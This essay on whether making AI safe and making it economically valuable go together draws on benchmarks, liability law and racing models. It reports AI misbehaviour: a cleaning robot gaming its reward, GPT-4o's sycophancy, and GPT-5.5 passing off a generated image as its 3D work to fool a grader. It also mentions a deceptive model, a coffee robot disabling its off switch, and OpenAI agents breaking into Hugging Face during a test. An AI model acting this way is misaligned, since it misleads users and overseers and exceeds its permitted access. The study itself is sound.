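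A firm that wants to sell a cleaning robot might reward it for each gram of dirt it collects. The robot may then learn to tip over plant pots so that there is more dirt to collect. Even if it does this skilfully, the firm doesn't yet have a cleaning robot it can sell. It has to improve the reward first, so by the time the robot cleans well, the firm has also made some progress in telling it what people want.

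This is a fairly modest claim about how development usually goes. It can be true even if training gives some capable systems slightly wrong goals, and it doesn't imply that the goals a system acquires along with its abilities will be safe.

Garfinkel's point is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since a superintelligent sand-counter remains possible even if no company's training would ever produce one. It does weaken an inference that people draw from the thesis, that a developer can finish the intelligence and leave the goal until later. That inference also assumes that giving a system abilities is independent of giving it goals. Similarly, a cake can in principle have any sweetness and any texture, but sugar affects both, so a baker can't settle one and leave the other for later. In the earlier notation, training data and rewards would belong to *c*, the choices that affect both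 value and risk.

One defence of the classic arguments is that people have applied them too directly to the real world, and that adding premises about how training works can repair them. Cotra's argument can serve as such a repair. The company she imagines gives its model abilities and motives through the same training, and the result is a deceptive model.

Modern language models fit Garfinkel's picture only partly, because developers do most of the capability work in pre-training and most of the directing afterwards. In that later stage, developers usually train a model on pairs of instructions and responses. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained models on the responses alone, and the models could still follow a wide range of instructions. The models had apparently learned to understand instructions in pre-training, and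 needed the later stage mainly to learn what a response looks like.

This supports Garfinkel's view to some extent, because an ability central to usefulness came from training that wasn't meant to produce it. But it also suggests that the directing stage can take little work. If so, somebody else could easily direct the same base model towards fraud.

### Constraints that create value

Beren Millidge argues in *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) that constraining a model can make it more valuable, though people often assume it must do the reverse. Instruction training and RLHF stop a language model from producing most of the text that the base model could. Yet Millidge considers base models "pretty much useless in practice for most economic tasks" and thinks the constraints created the economic value, because useful text makes up a much larger share of what the tuned model can still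 produce.

Suppose, for example, that a base model could give a customer any of 1,000 replies, and 20 of them are useful. A reply chosen at random is then useful 2% of the time. Tuning rules out 970 of the replies, including 2 of the useful ones. Now 18 of the remaining 30 are useful, or 60%. The model has lost two useful replies, but the customer gets a useful one 30 times as often.

Millidge exaggerates a little, since OpenAI had customers for GPT-3 while its alignment problem was unsolved. Some were evidently willing to use a model that was hard to direct, and instruction training presumably brought in many more people who were not. His broader point still holds, because capability has more than one dimension, and buyers will often accept a model that can do fewer kinds of tasks if it does them more reliably.

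If alignment makes products better, a company should be able to sell it. Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier defended the orthogonality thesis, co-founded such a company, Aligned AI, with Rebecca Gorman. It launched in February 2022 as a benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose as well as a commercial one, according to the EA Forum's *Aligned AI*. Gorman has said that she used to ask Armstrong how alignment research would get into real systems, and he would answer that laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind would build it in. She would then ask about everybody else, and they founded the company in response to that question.

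In *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, Armstrong proposes to start by selling alignment as a service for limited AIs, so that it is in use throughout the industry before anyone builds a general one. The service would use what he calls value extrapolation, methods for extending the concepts and preferences an AI has learned in familiar situations to new ones. He thinks this is necessary for alignment and almost sufficient. He also thinks it "scales down as well as up", because companies already want algorithms that don't misbehave when conditions change, and that become cautious and ask for guidance when an instruction is ambiguous.

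Armstrong gives the example of an AI that might conclude from its training that its goal is either to make people happy or to make more videos of happy people. The second goal fits the training better. He thinks the AI will be safer if it considers that its developers may have meant the first, and pursues both.

Several readers doubted there was much demand for limited alignment services. One thought selling them might be as much a problem of persuasion as of engineering, and advised Armstrong to combine them with services companies already wanted, such as help with privacy and bias. Another asked why companies would buy them if no government regulated the problem they solved. A third asked whether Armstrong could align a language model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and roughly what that would cost. Armstrong told this reader to contact Gorman.

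These doubts are a problem for the usefulness argument, because if alignment is essential to value, companies shouldn't need much persuading to pay for it. One explanation is that they pay only for the part that visibly improves the product, which developers can often supply themselves. Armstrong was offering something more general, and starting a company shows that he believed there was demand for it but doesn't prove that there was.

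### Beyond the tasks a user can check

The steering problem, GPT-3 and instruction training establish most firmly that a product needs to be aligned with its user on tasks the user can check. But Wentworth said he cared about aligning weak systems like GPT-3 only as practice for aligning more powerful ones, or so far as it was profitable, which he called "a different matter".

An AI can be profitable in familiar situations and still be unsafe in unfamiliar ones. Suppose the customer for Armstrong's AI runs a video service. An AI that wants to make people happy and an AI that wants more videos of happy people might deliver much the same product for years. The customer would learn which one he had only when the AI gained some other way to affect people, perhaps by paying them to smile. Christiano gives a related warning in *The state of the steering problem*. If a method learns people's motives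 without a principled account of what counts as a mistake, an AI built with it might "know" that people were making a mistake and still not care. Such an AI could be an excellent product for routine work, where people give few seriously mistaken orders.

A flaw that each employer can tolerate may, over long periods, become intolerable for society as a whole. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan asked Christiano how a misaligned AI could be so much worse than a really bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison quite good, but he imagined a world in which machines do virtually all the important cognitive work, so that "for every flesh and blood human there were 10 bad employees". A bad employee may still be worth his wages because his colleagues notice and correct his mistakes. If most of his colleagues are machines with the same flaw, few people are left to do so, even though each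 machine may have been worth its price when the firm bought it.

Closer alignment with the user can be worse for third parties than no alignment. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that, for now, developers are aligning AI with the aims of private companies. Those aims can conflict with other people's interests. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a research summary from January 2026, describes a study in which fine-tuning language models to win engagement, purchases or votes could weaken their alignment with social values. Christiano's definition of usefulness gives some protection here because it rules out significant extra side effects, whereas a seller's definition that counts only purchases does not.

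### Whether the same methods extend

The best reply is that customers won't be satisfied for long with tasks they can check. The most valuable work is often work the buyer can't do or even judge, and a solution to the steering problem has to keep working however capable the AI becomes. Long jobs also demand much more reliability. If an agent goes astray on 1% of its steps, independently each time, it completes a 100-step job without going astray only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To reach 90%, it must go astray on only about 0.1% of steps. A company that wants to sell agents for long jobs therefore has to make them about ten times as reliable at each step, and the methods that achieve this may also be methods that safety needs. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes a hypothetical best case, in which a technique removes the existential risk and improves capabilities so much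 that every competitor has to adopt it.

Millidge adds that nobody would buy some dangerous abilities. In the paperclip maximiser story, an AI kills everybody because it expects to fill the universe with paperclips over billions of years. Nobody today would pay for an AI that plans so far ahead, so a developer would lose little by ruling that out. He is right about billions of years, but customers do want agents that finish their errands, and Russell's coffee robot had a reason to disable its off switch even though its plan ended at the coffee shop.

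Whether current methods will extend to harder tasks is less certain. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, writes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that making today's AI more aligned doesn't require a solution that scales indefinitely. He reports that alignment training took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and that by the time he was writing the company could produce a pretty good model within three. But he expects the same techniques to stop working at some point on more capable models, particularly once the models take on tasks that humans struggle with. Wentworth compares such techniques to a wooden truss bridge, a design that works over a short distance and is certain to fail over a long enough one, though nobody knows how long that is.

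Whether companies have a commercial reason to replace failing alignment methods depends on how the methods fail. If the methods get worse gradually and customers notice, companies will have a strong reason to replace them before the consequences are severe. But if the methods fail by producing models that are better at satisfying whoever checks their work, sales may keep rising. Customers may also never notice harm to strangers. Developers can use the same methods to train a model to refuse to harm strangers, but a user who wanted the harm won't pay extra for the refusal.

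## What is economic value made of?

A chatbot's refusal to write a phishing email is worth nothing to the fraudster who asked for the email, but it may be worth thousands of dollars to the people he would have robbed. Whether the refusal adds to the chatbot's economic value depends on whose gains and losses one counts. Total welfare includes the victims' losses, but revenue and the fraudster's willingness to pay (the most he would give for the email) do not.

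### One sale counted five ways

Suppose a company sells access to an AI system that costs nothing to produce or run. Two buyers would each pay up to $30 for it. The company charges $20, and both buy. The system also harms a third person, who had no part in the sale. The harm amounts to $50 in one version of the example and $70 in the other.

| | Harm of $50 | Harm of $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40 | $40 |
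| Buyers' total willingness to pay | $60 | $60 |
| Buyers' surplus (willingness to pay minus price) | $20 | $20 |
| Total welfare (willingness to pay minus harm) | +$10 | −$10 |

Only the last row changes. Neither an investor who read the company's accounts nor an economist who surveyed its customers could tell which version had happened.

Revenue can be a poor measure of value even when nobody gets hurt. If the company raised its price to $30, both buyers would still be willing to buy, but only just. Revenue would rise to $60 and the buyers' surplus would fall to zero, but the system would do no more good than before. If the company gave the system away, it would earn nothing and the buyers would keep the whole $60 of value. A free chatbot can therefore be worth a great deal to people while losing money for its owner.

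Another answer comes from national accounting. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces. If the buyers are households in the company's own country, the two sales add $40 to GDP, and statisticians subtract nothing for the harm. If the injured person then pays a technician $50 to repair her computer, GDP rises by another $50, although the repair only restores what she had before. When the buyer is a business, statisticians treat the AI system as an input and count the final product it helps make.

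### Where prices and values part

The usual case for trusting prices goes back to Adam Smith. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* restates it with a baker who earns more by making tastier or cheaper bread, so his self-interest benefits his neighbours. But if the bakery is noisy, the noise is an externality, and the baker has no selfish reason to take it into account.

AI Impacts' *Misalignment and misuse* describes a much larger version of the same problem. A man called Bob chooses to use a misaligned AI because it suits him. The result is that "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future", and everyone else is worse off. Better information might not change Bob's mind, because he is getting what he wants. The essay calls this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

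Prices also give more weight to the wants of people with more money. Economists often assume that the same percentage of income matters about equally to everyone. On that assumption, somebody who earns $10,000 a year and would pay $30 for something wants it about as much as somebody who earns $100,000 and would pay $300, but a company that can serve only one of them will serve the richer one. If AI drives down wages, people who depend on them will have less to spend, and prices will give their wants less weight.

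Using total welfare doesn't automatically avoid this problem, because somebody has to put a price on the harm. Suppose the victim in the $70 version is poor and could afford only $5 to prevent the injury. An economist who measures the harm by what the victim would pay to prevent it gets a total of +$55 and approves of the sale, but one who measures it by the compensation the victim would need gets −$10.

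Future people can't buy anything today. Even a company that knew it would have to pay for a distant harm might do little to avoid it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a $1 million bill due in a century has a present value of about $7,600.

Another difficulty is that products can change what people want. Imagine a woman who would pay $5 a month for a companion chatbot before trying it. A year later she would pay $40, partly because she has stopped seeing her friends. Her willingness to pay has risen, but it is hard to say whether the chatbot has done her any good.

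Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, which studies how to align AI and markets with what people value, thinks that purchases reveal very little about how people want to live. In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Joe Edelman on Full-Stack AI Alignment*, he points out that a shopper's choice of toothpaste may show something about price or flavour, but the shopper can choose only from what is on the shelf. Social media recommenders have the same limitation because they learn from clicks on what they showed. Edelman would ask people why they chose as they did, because people often mention what matters to them when they explain their choices.

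He also suggests telling an improvement in someone's wants from a mere difference by asking whether the person would have welcomed the change beforehand. Someone who likes vanilla doesn't need a wiser person to teach him to prefer chocolate, but a manager who is bad at hiring may be glad to learn from someone who notices better things in a candidate. The woman with the chatbot could ask herself whether she would have welcomed the change in her wants, but her monthly payments don't show whether she would have.

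### A dilemma for the entanglement argument

These distinctions complicate the claim that an unsafe AI cannot be economically valuable. If "value" means revenue, a dangerous system can be valuable until it fails. Suppose a system earns its owner $10 million a month and has a 1% chance each month of an accident that does $5 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $50 million a month, five times the revenue. Yet the owner has about an 89% chance (0.99^12) of getting through a year without an accident, collecting $120 million and looking prudent.

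If "value" means total welfare, with every harm included, the same system has negative value. The entanglement thesis is then true, but only because the definition counts harm against value, and an engineer learns nothing from that about how to build the system. A drug company could likewise call a medicine valuable only if its benefits exceed its side effects, but its chemists would still have to find out whether the molecule that lowers blood pressure also damages the liver.

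In the earlier notation, counting every harm in full means measuring value as V − λR with λ = 1. This sets the weight given to risk but doesn't show whether V and R depend on the same design choices, the subject of the engineering dispute. The definition may still be useful to a government, since it is a good reason not to judge AI policy by the industry's sales.

Some alignment researchers have argued that the problems of making AI valuable and making it safe are entangled, because a developer has to make a model aligned, robust and reliable to deploy it and get economic value from it. One objection is that plenty of software earns money without being any of those things in a demanding sense. For example, a firm that trades shares by algorithm can use profit as the training signal, which closely matches what the firm wants. It can also limit its losses by letting the algorithm control only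 a small fraction of the fund. Such a firm doesn't need a model with good motives, because one that only pretended to care about profit would do just as well for as long as it kept up the pretence.

A defender can reply that the argument concerns transformative AI, meaning systems whose effect on the world is comparable to the industrial revolution. Nobody can cap the losses from such systems by limiting a trading account, and a trading program is unlikely to become one. The critic can answer that the firm caps only the ordinary losses it expects. Spending more on ability and nothing on safety may never look unprofitable to the firm before a catastrophe. Both sides could be right about the systems they have in mind, so the argument is stronger as a claim about particular products than about AI in general.

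### What informed buyers would pay

Between revenue and total welfare lies a more useful meaning: what buyers would pay if they understood the product. Return to the two buyers who would each pay $30, and suppose they hadn't known that the system might do $80 of damage to their own files. If *p* is the chance of that damage, an informed buyer who cares only about the average outcome would pay

30 − 80*p*.

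At a 5% chance, she would pay up to $26, so she would still buy at the $20 price. At 12.5% she would pay at most $20, and above that she wouldn't buy. The seller now has a reason to work on safety, because cutting the chance from 10% to 5% makes the system worth $4 more to each of the two buyers. A repair that costs less than $8 could therefore pay for itself.

On this reading, the dispute is substantive because it depends on facts, such as how much of a system's likely damage falls on its buyers and how much they could learn before paying. A coding agent that deletes its customer's database hurts the customer, so an informed buyer would pay a lot to avoid that. An agent that leaks personal details from the database hurts mostly other people, so how much the buyer would pay to avoid the leak depends on her conscience and on whether the law holds her liable.

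In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher LaCroix (2026) gives a framework for separating these matters. He adapts it from economics, where a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent whose aims or knowledge may differ from her own. Misalignment can arise along three axes: the system's formal objective may miss the true goal, the people in charge may lack information about what the system does, and the people affected may want different things. Improvement along one axis doesn't guarantee improvement along another. For example, giving buyers more information doesn't help a neighbour whose interests conflict with theirs. LaCroix therefore thinks the right question is whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost".

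The price of a system can leave out most of the harm it may cause, even when buyers are fully informed and are among the potential victims. Suppose each sale adds a one-in-a-trillion chance of a disaster that kills everybody. Selling 100 million copies would then create a total risk of about one in 10,000. A fully informed buyer who values her own life at $10 million would reduce the price she is willing to pay by only a thousandth of a cent, which is one trillionth of $10 million. If the world's 8 billion people all value their lives as she does, the expected harm from her purchase is $80,000. She would take the harm to others into account only if she cared about strangers or a rule made her count them.

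"Informed" is also ambiguous. Economists distinguish not knowing what an agent is like before hiring it from not being able to see what it does afterwards, and a buyer of AI may face both problems. If an informed buyer must know a model's hidden aims, then no real buyer is informed, and the informed price is as much an ideal as total welfare. If she need only know what current tests can reveal, a model that behaves well in every test will sell for a high price whatever its aims. Better tests would bring its price closer to what it is really worth to her. Value to buyers and safety for buyers could therefore become more closely linked as testing improves, even if the models stayed the same.

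### What people would do with an aligned AI

Suppose developers solved the buyers' problem completely and could sell AIs that did just what their users wanted. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, predicts that people would use them mainly to increase their own consumption. He bases this on how people spend money now. In 2019, gifts and charity made up 3.1% of the median American household's spending, and most of the rest went on things like housing and vehicles. People today are many times richer than their ancestors and still spend most of what they have on themselves, their families and their friends. Barnett argues that aligned AI would, to a first approximation, make people richer again, so he expects them to keep spending this way.

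He also thinks companies would have little reason to build AIs with nobler aims. Employers want workers who serve their interests, and a person who insisted on working for all sentient life would have trouble finding a job. Aligned AIs might still obey the law and ordinary moral norms, as selfish people do. But those norms reflect how people already behave. Most people eat meat, for instance, though many privately dislike the suffering it causes. Barnett thinks people could similarly accept suffering in AIs if systems that were able to suffer turned out to be more productive or cheaper to train.

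One objection is that selfish wants may run out. Once everybody is extremely rich, most spending might come from a few people whose moral aims could absorb any amount of money. Barnett doubts this, because growing wealth hasn't obviously led people to give away a larger share of their income. Another objection is that people also pay for self-restraint. Someone might buy an AI that tricks her into following her exercise plan, and voters might jointly pay for one that protects their grandchildren from the voters' own short-sightedness. Barnett admits that the spending figures are only a rough measure of altruism. They are better evidence of what will sell, which is what matters for economic value.

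His prediction depends on distinguishing three things a developer might align an AI with. Task preferences are what a user wants from a particular job. Human values are the moral concerns people actually have. Idealised values are the ones they would have if they knew more and had thought longer. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant for a letter that will persuade a tenant to leave. An assistant aligned only with his task preferences writes the most effective letter. One aligned with human values refuses to lie about the tenant's legal rights. One aligned with idealised values might have objections that neither the landlord nor the tenant has thought of, just as a medieval landlord might not have foreseen modern objections to serfdom.

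Developers can cheaply collect thousands of ratings of letters, and customers pay for better letters, but nobody can collect ratings of just societies in the same way. Training a model to refuse harmful requests brings in some human values, though most commercial pressure is to satisfy task preferences. Instruction training is the best evidence for entanglement so far, but it showed only that aligning a model with a user's task preferences makes it more valuable to that user.

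Even this kind of alignment does not require shared aims. A machine that cared only about paperclips could do honest office work for a wage and spend the wage on paperclips. Both sides would gain, as strangers usually do when they trade. The arrangement would be safe as long as honest work remained the machine's best way of getting paperclips. The employer could see the value of the work in its accounts, but could not tell from them whether the machine was about to find a better way.

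### How researchers measure valuable work

Researchers have tried to measure economic value more directly by giving AI systems the kinds of work people are paid to do. For the benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, then the mainly digital occupations in each sector that earn the most in total wages. The resulting 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and property managers, together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert seven hours and ends in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

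For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which. The blinding is imperfect, because OpenAI's models tended to use telltale dashes and Grok, xAI's model, sometimes referred to itself by name. In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026.

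The losses give some support to the last section's argument about usefulness. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they failed to follow instructions fully. GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting, which Patwardhan and colleagues reduced by prompting it to check its work carefully. The new prompt got rid of black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files, and a set of such changes raised its win rate by five percentage points. GPT-5 could already produce clean files, and better instructions made its work more valuable.

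*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is a harder test. It uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work. The projects range from architecture and animation to data analysis, and on average they cost $633 and took 29 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

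The best agent at the start, Manus, passed 2.5% of the time. Many of the failures were crude, such as corrupt files, childlike drawings, or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues also added up the prices of the projects that each agent completed. Manus earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it had mostly finished the cheaper jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 both had an automation rate of 2.1%, but Sonnet's projects were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

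A further measure, autoflation, comes closer to buyers' surplus. It is the percentage by which the total cost of a set of projects falls if clients use an AI wherever it succeeds more cheaply than people do. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them. If an AI can do only the second, at a cost of $20, the total falls from $1,000 to $820, and autoflation is 18%. An AI that did the same project for $250 would have the same automation rate but save clients no money.

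Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1% that month. The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. Since half the projects had cost $200 or less, some of its successes may have saved a client very little.

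In February 2026, the best published scores were 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index, though both benchmarks are meant to measure economically valuable work. Brand and Burnham attribute the gap partly to longer projects and partly to AI models' weakness at visual work. They expect models that improve on either benchmark to become more useful in practice, but more as assistants than as replacements for workers. The tasks in both benchmarks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, whereas much of an office job is finding out what people want. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that require a team or conversations with the client.

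For safety, the more important omission is everything outside the finished work. Graders compare only files, so an agent that copied a client's passwords while drawing a floor plan would get the same score as one that didn't, provided the plan was good. The comparisons also count a misplaced logo and a ruinous error in a contract as one loss each. GDPval selects occupations by total wages, which excludes unpaid care of a child or a sick parent. The benchmarks estimate what buyers might pay for a piece of work, but don't account for the third person in the $70 example.

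Other rankings are less informative about absolute value. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses OpenAI's tasks but compares models only with each other, on the Elo scale used in chess. By November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, against 1600 for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the usual scale, the leader would win about 82% of comparisons between the two, but a client might still reject both models' work. A stronger model also doesn't always do better. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier version of the test, though it beat Sol at automating business workflows. Astra also took about half as many steps per task.

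### When a proxy comes under pressure

As models improve, checking their work becomes expensive, which makes a cheaper judge attractive. The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent for this job, which opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. The testers adjusted the agent until it agreed with human evaluators that four earlier models passed about 3% of the time, then tried it on two newer models. It still ranked the models well, but it passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 on 18.8%, compared with 8.33%.

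GPT-5.5's attempt at an architecture project shows how this can happen. The client of a bathroom redesign wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders, which are pictures that software produces from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen 3D model and an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator. To catch the fake, the judge had to open the 3D file and inspect it, and AI agents are still bad at operating 3D modeling software. A good picture used to be a fair sign of a good model, because the only way to get the picture was to build the model.

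This is a general weakness of proxies. A proxy may track the real goal over the range of behaviour people have seen, but diverge from it when a system pushes the score higher. Suppose a company can set its chatbot's level of flattery, *f*, from 0 to 5. Users' approval is 60 + 10*f* − *f*², and the real usefulness of the answers is 60 + 4*f* − 2*f*², both in points.

| Flattery, *f* | Approval | Usefulness |
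|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 69 | 62 |
| 3 | 81 | 54 |
| 5 | 85 | 30 |

A little warmth improves both approval and usefulness, perhaps because users explain themselves better to a friendly assistant. A company that tested only the first step would conclude that approval was a good guide to usefulness. If it then trained the chatbot for the highest approval, it would raise warmth to 5 and halve the chatbot's usefulness.

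Something like this happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and published accounts of the episode on 29 April and 2 May. It wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and that such behaviour could be a safety concern, including for users' mental health.

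According to the second account, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought this was often a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model because the numbers were favourable. It adjusted the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

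The update probably made GPT-4o more valuable if value means immediate approval. But judged by what informed users would have wanted, it made the model both a worse product and a less safe one, as the entanglement thesis predicts. The quick reversal also gives some support to LeCun's view that companies correct bad objectives once they see the results. However, this flattery was so blatant that users were soon publicly posting examples. A milder version, near the middle of the table, might have kept its good ratings and attracted no complaints. OpenAI has since promised to hold back a model over worrying behaviour even when tests on users look good.

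## Will markets pay for safety?

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Users could see the fault, it affected them directly, and they could easily switch to another chatbot. Most safety problems give a company less reason to hurry. For the profit motive alone to produce safe AI, four conditions have to hold:

1. Buyers can observe how safe a system is.
2. The people it harms can make the seller pay.
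3. The seller can afford the damages.
4. Rivals cannot gain by skipping the safety work.

The developer of the hypothetical coding assistant had reason to install a permission filter only if it took into account more than a fifth of the expected damage. The first three conditions largely determine what share of the damage a profit-seeking company takes into account, and the fourth determines whether it can act on that without losing the market.

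### Hidden faults and injured strangers

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out the standard economics of product safety and ask how well it fits AI. If everybody knew how much harm each product would do and markets worked perfectly, companies would spend the right amount on safety without anyone forcing them.

Suppose two companies sell similar AI agents, and one spends an extra $3 per customer on safety work that saves each customer $10 in expected damage. If customers can tell which agent is safer, that company can charge up to $10 more and earn up to $7 more per customer. If they can't, both agents sell at the same price and the safer company earns $3 less per customer.

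Buyers of AI often can't tell how safe a system is. The developer may not know either, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety even if it is honest. Customers could wait for accidents and learn from them, which works tolerably well for mistakes like deleted files but not for a disaster that nobody can undo.

When the injured person isn't a customer, sales may not suffer at all, so someone has to make the company pay for the harm. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, the largest copyright settlement in history according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). The claimants knew which company to sue, and copyright law already gave them grounds. It is much harder to make a company pay for a general loss of trust in what people read online, which Askell and colleagues give as an example of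 a harm too diffuse to attribute to one company.

Even a victim who knows which company hurt him may lose in court. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that American law generally requires the victim to prove negligence. To do that, the victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system doesn't count. Such a precaution is hard to name if nobody knows how to make that type of system safe.

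### Damages beyond a company's means

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in harm, roughly what the world produces in a year. The expected loss to society is $1 trillion. The company that built the system is worth $100 billion, so it can lose no more than that even if a court holds it responsible for all the harm, and its expected loss is at most $1 billion. A measure that removed the risk for $5 billion would save society 200 times that amount. But the company would pay at least five times what it saves, so if it cares only about profit, it will refuse.

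Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages it is liable for. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives figures that suggest how easily this could happen. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, more than the company in the example could pay, and one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion.

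Larger companies have a stronger incentive to pay for safety because they have more to lose. A company would have to be worth $500 billion before the $5 billion measure paid for itself. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, so on the same assumptions, a company of that size would spend up to $3.8 billion on it.

The cap also affects which precautions a company chooses. Halving the chance of the disaster would be worth $500 million to the $100 billion company. But reducing the harm from $100 trillion to $1 trillion, with the chance unchanged, would be worth nothing to the company, because either amount would bankrupt it. Companies may therefore be especially likely to neglect ways of containing a disaster that has already begun.

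A trillion dollars is a modest amount to spend on avoiding a 1% risk, by the standards governments use to value lives. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head, and $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. Jones also estimates that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of its GDP during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

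### Racing against a careless rival

A company that could afford the damages might still skip the safety work if the delay would make it lose the market. For example, suppose two equally matched companies are competing for a market that will bring the winner $10 billion. If both do the safety work, or both skip it, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips it, that company has an 80% chance. A company's best choice depends on how much it would expect to pay for accidents if it skipped the work and won. The table gives its expected profit in billions of dollars.

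| Accident costs for a careless winner | Rival is careful: be careful / skip | Rival skips: be careful / skip | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 / 5.6 | 2.0 / 3.5 | Skip |
| 4 | 5.0 / 4.8 | 2.0 / 3.0 | Copy the rival |
| 7 | 5.0 / 2.4 | 2.0 / 1.5 | Be careful |

When accidents cost $3 billion, each company does better to skip the safety work whatever its rival does, so both end up with $3.5 billion instead of $5 billion. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. At $4 billion, a company is willing to be careful as long as it trusts its rival to do the same. At $7 billion, it does better to be careful even if its rival is careless. Askell and colleagues suspect that drug companies, which also gain by being early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have together made their failures expensive enough.

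The pressure is weaker if coming first isn't worth much. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race among many companies to build AI that can match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. As more companies join, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. Beyond a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though winning has a negative expected value. This can be rational if losing would be worse. For example, a company might expect to lose $1 billion if it wins, counting the chance of a catastrophe, but $3 billion if a rival wins, because it would suffer in the same catastrophe without having had the prize.

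The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, suggests that the model helps explain why the heads of some AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. The model assumes that coming first is enormously valuable, so it can't show whether companies are right to think so.

### Why some expect the market to manage

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor remain fairly optimistic despite these problems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that many industries have raced to the bottom on safety, including American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories. Those races ended once regulation made companies bear the costs of their carelessness. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much the same with AI, and think market forces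 will often be enough on their own, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

Their best example is the self-driving car. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively and had a worse safety record, and Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture. Cruise was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was part of the reason for Waymo's success, but they also say Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so the example supports relying on regulated markets. It also helps that the harm from a car crash is visible and the manufacturer is known. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still argue about what harm the recommendation algorithms do. They think market forces arguably failed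 there.

They also expect customers to be careful. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Customers' caution also can't prevent accidents that happen before there are any customers, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026.

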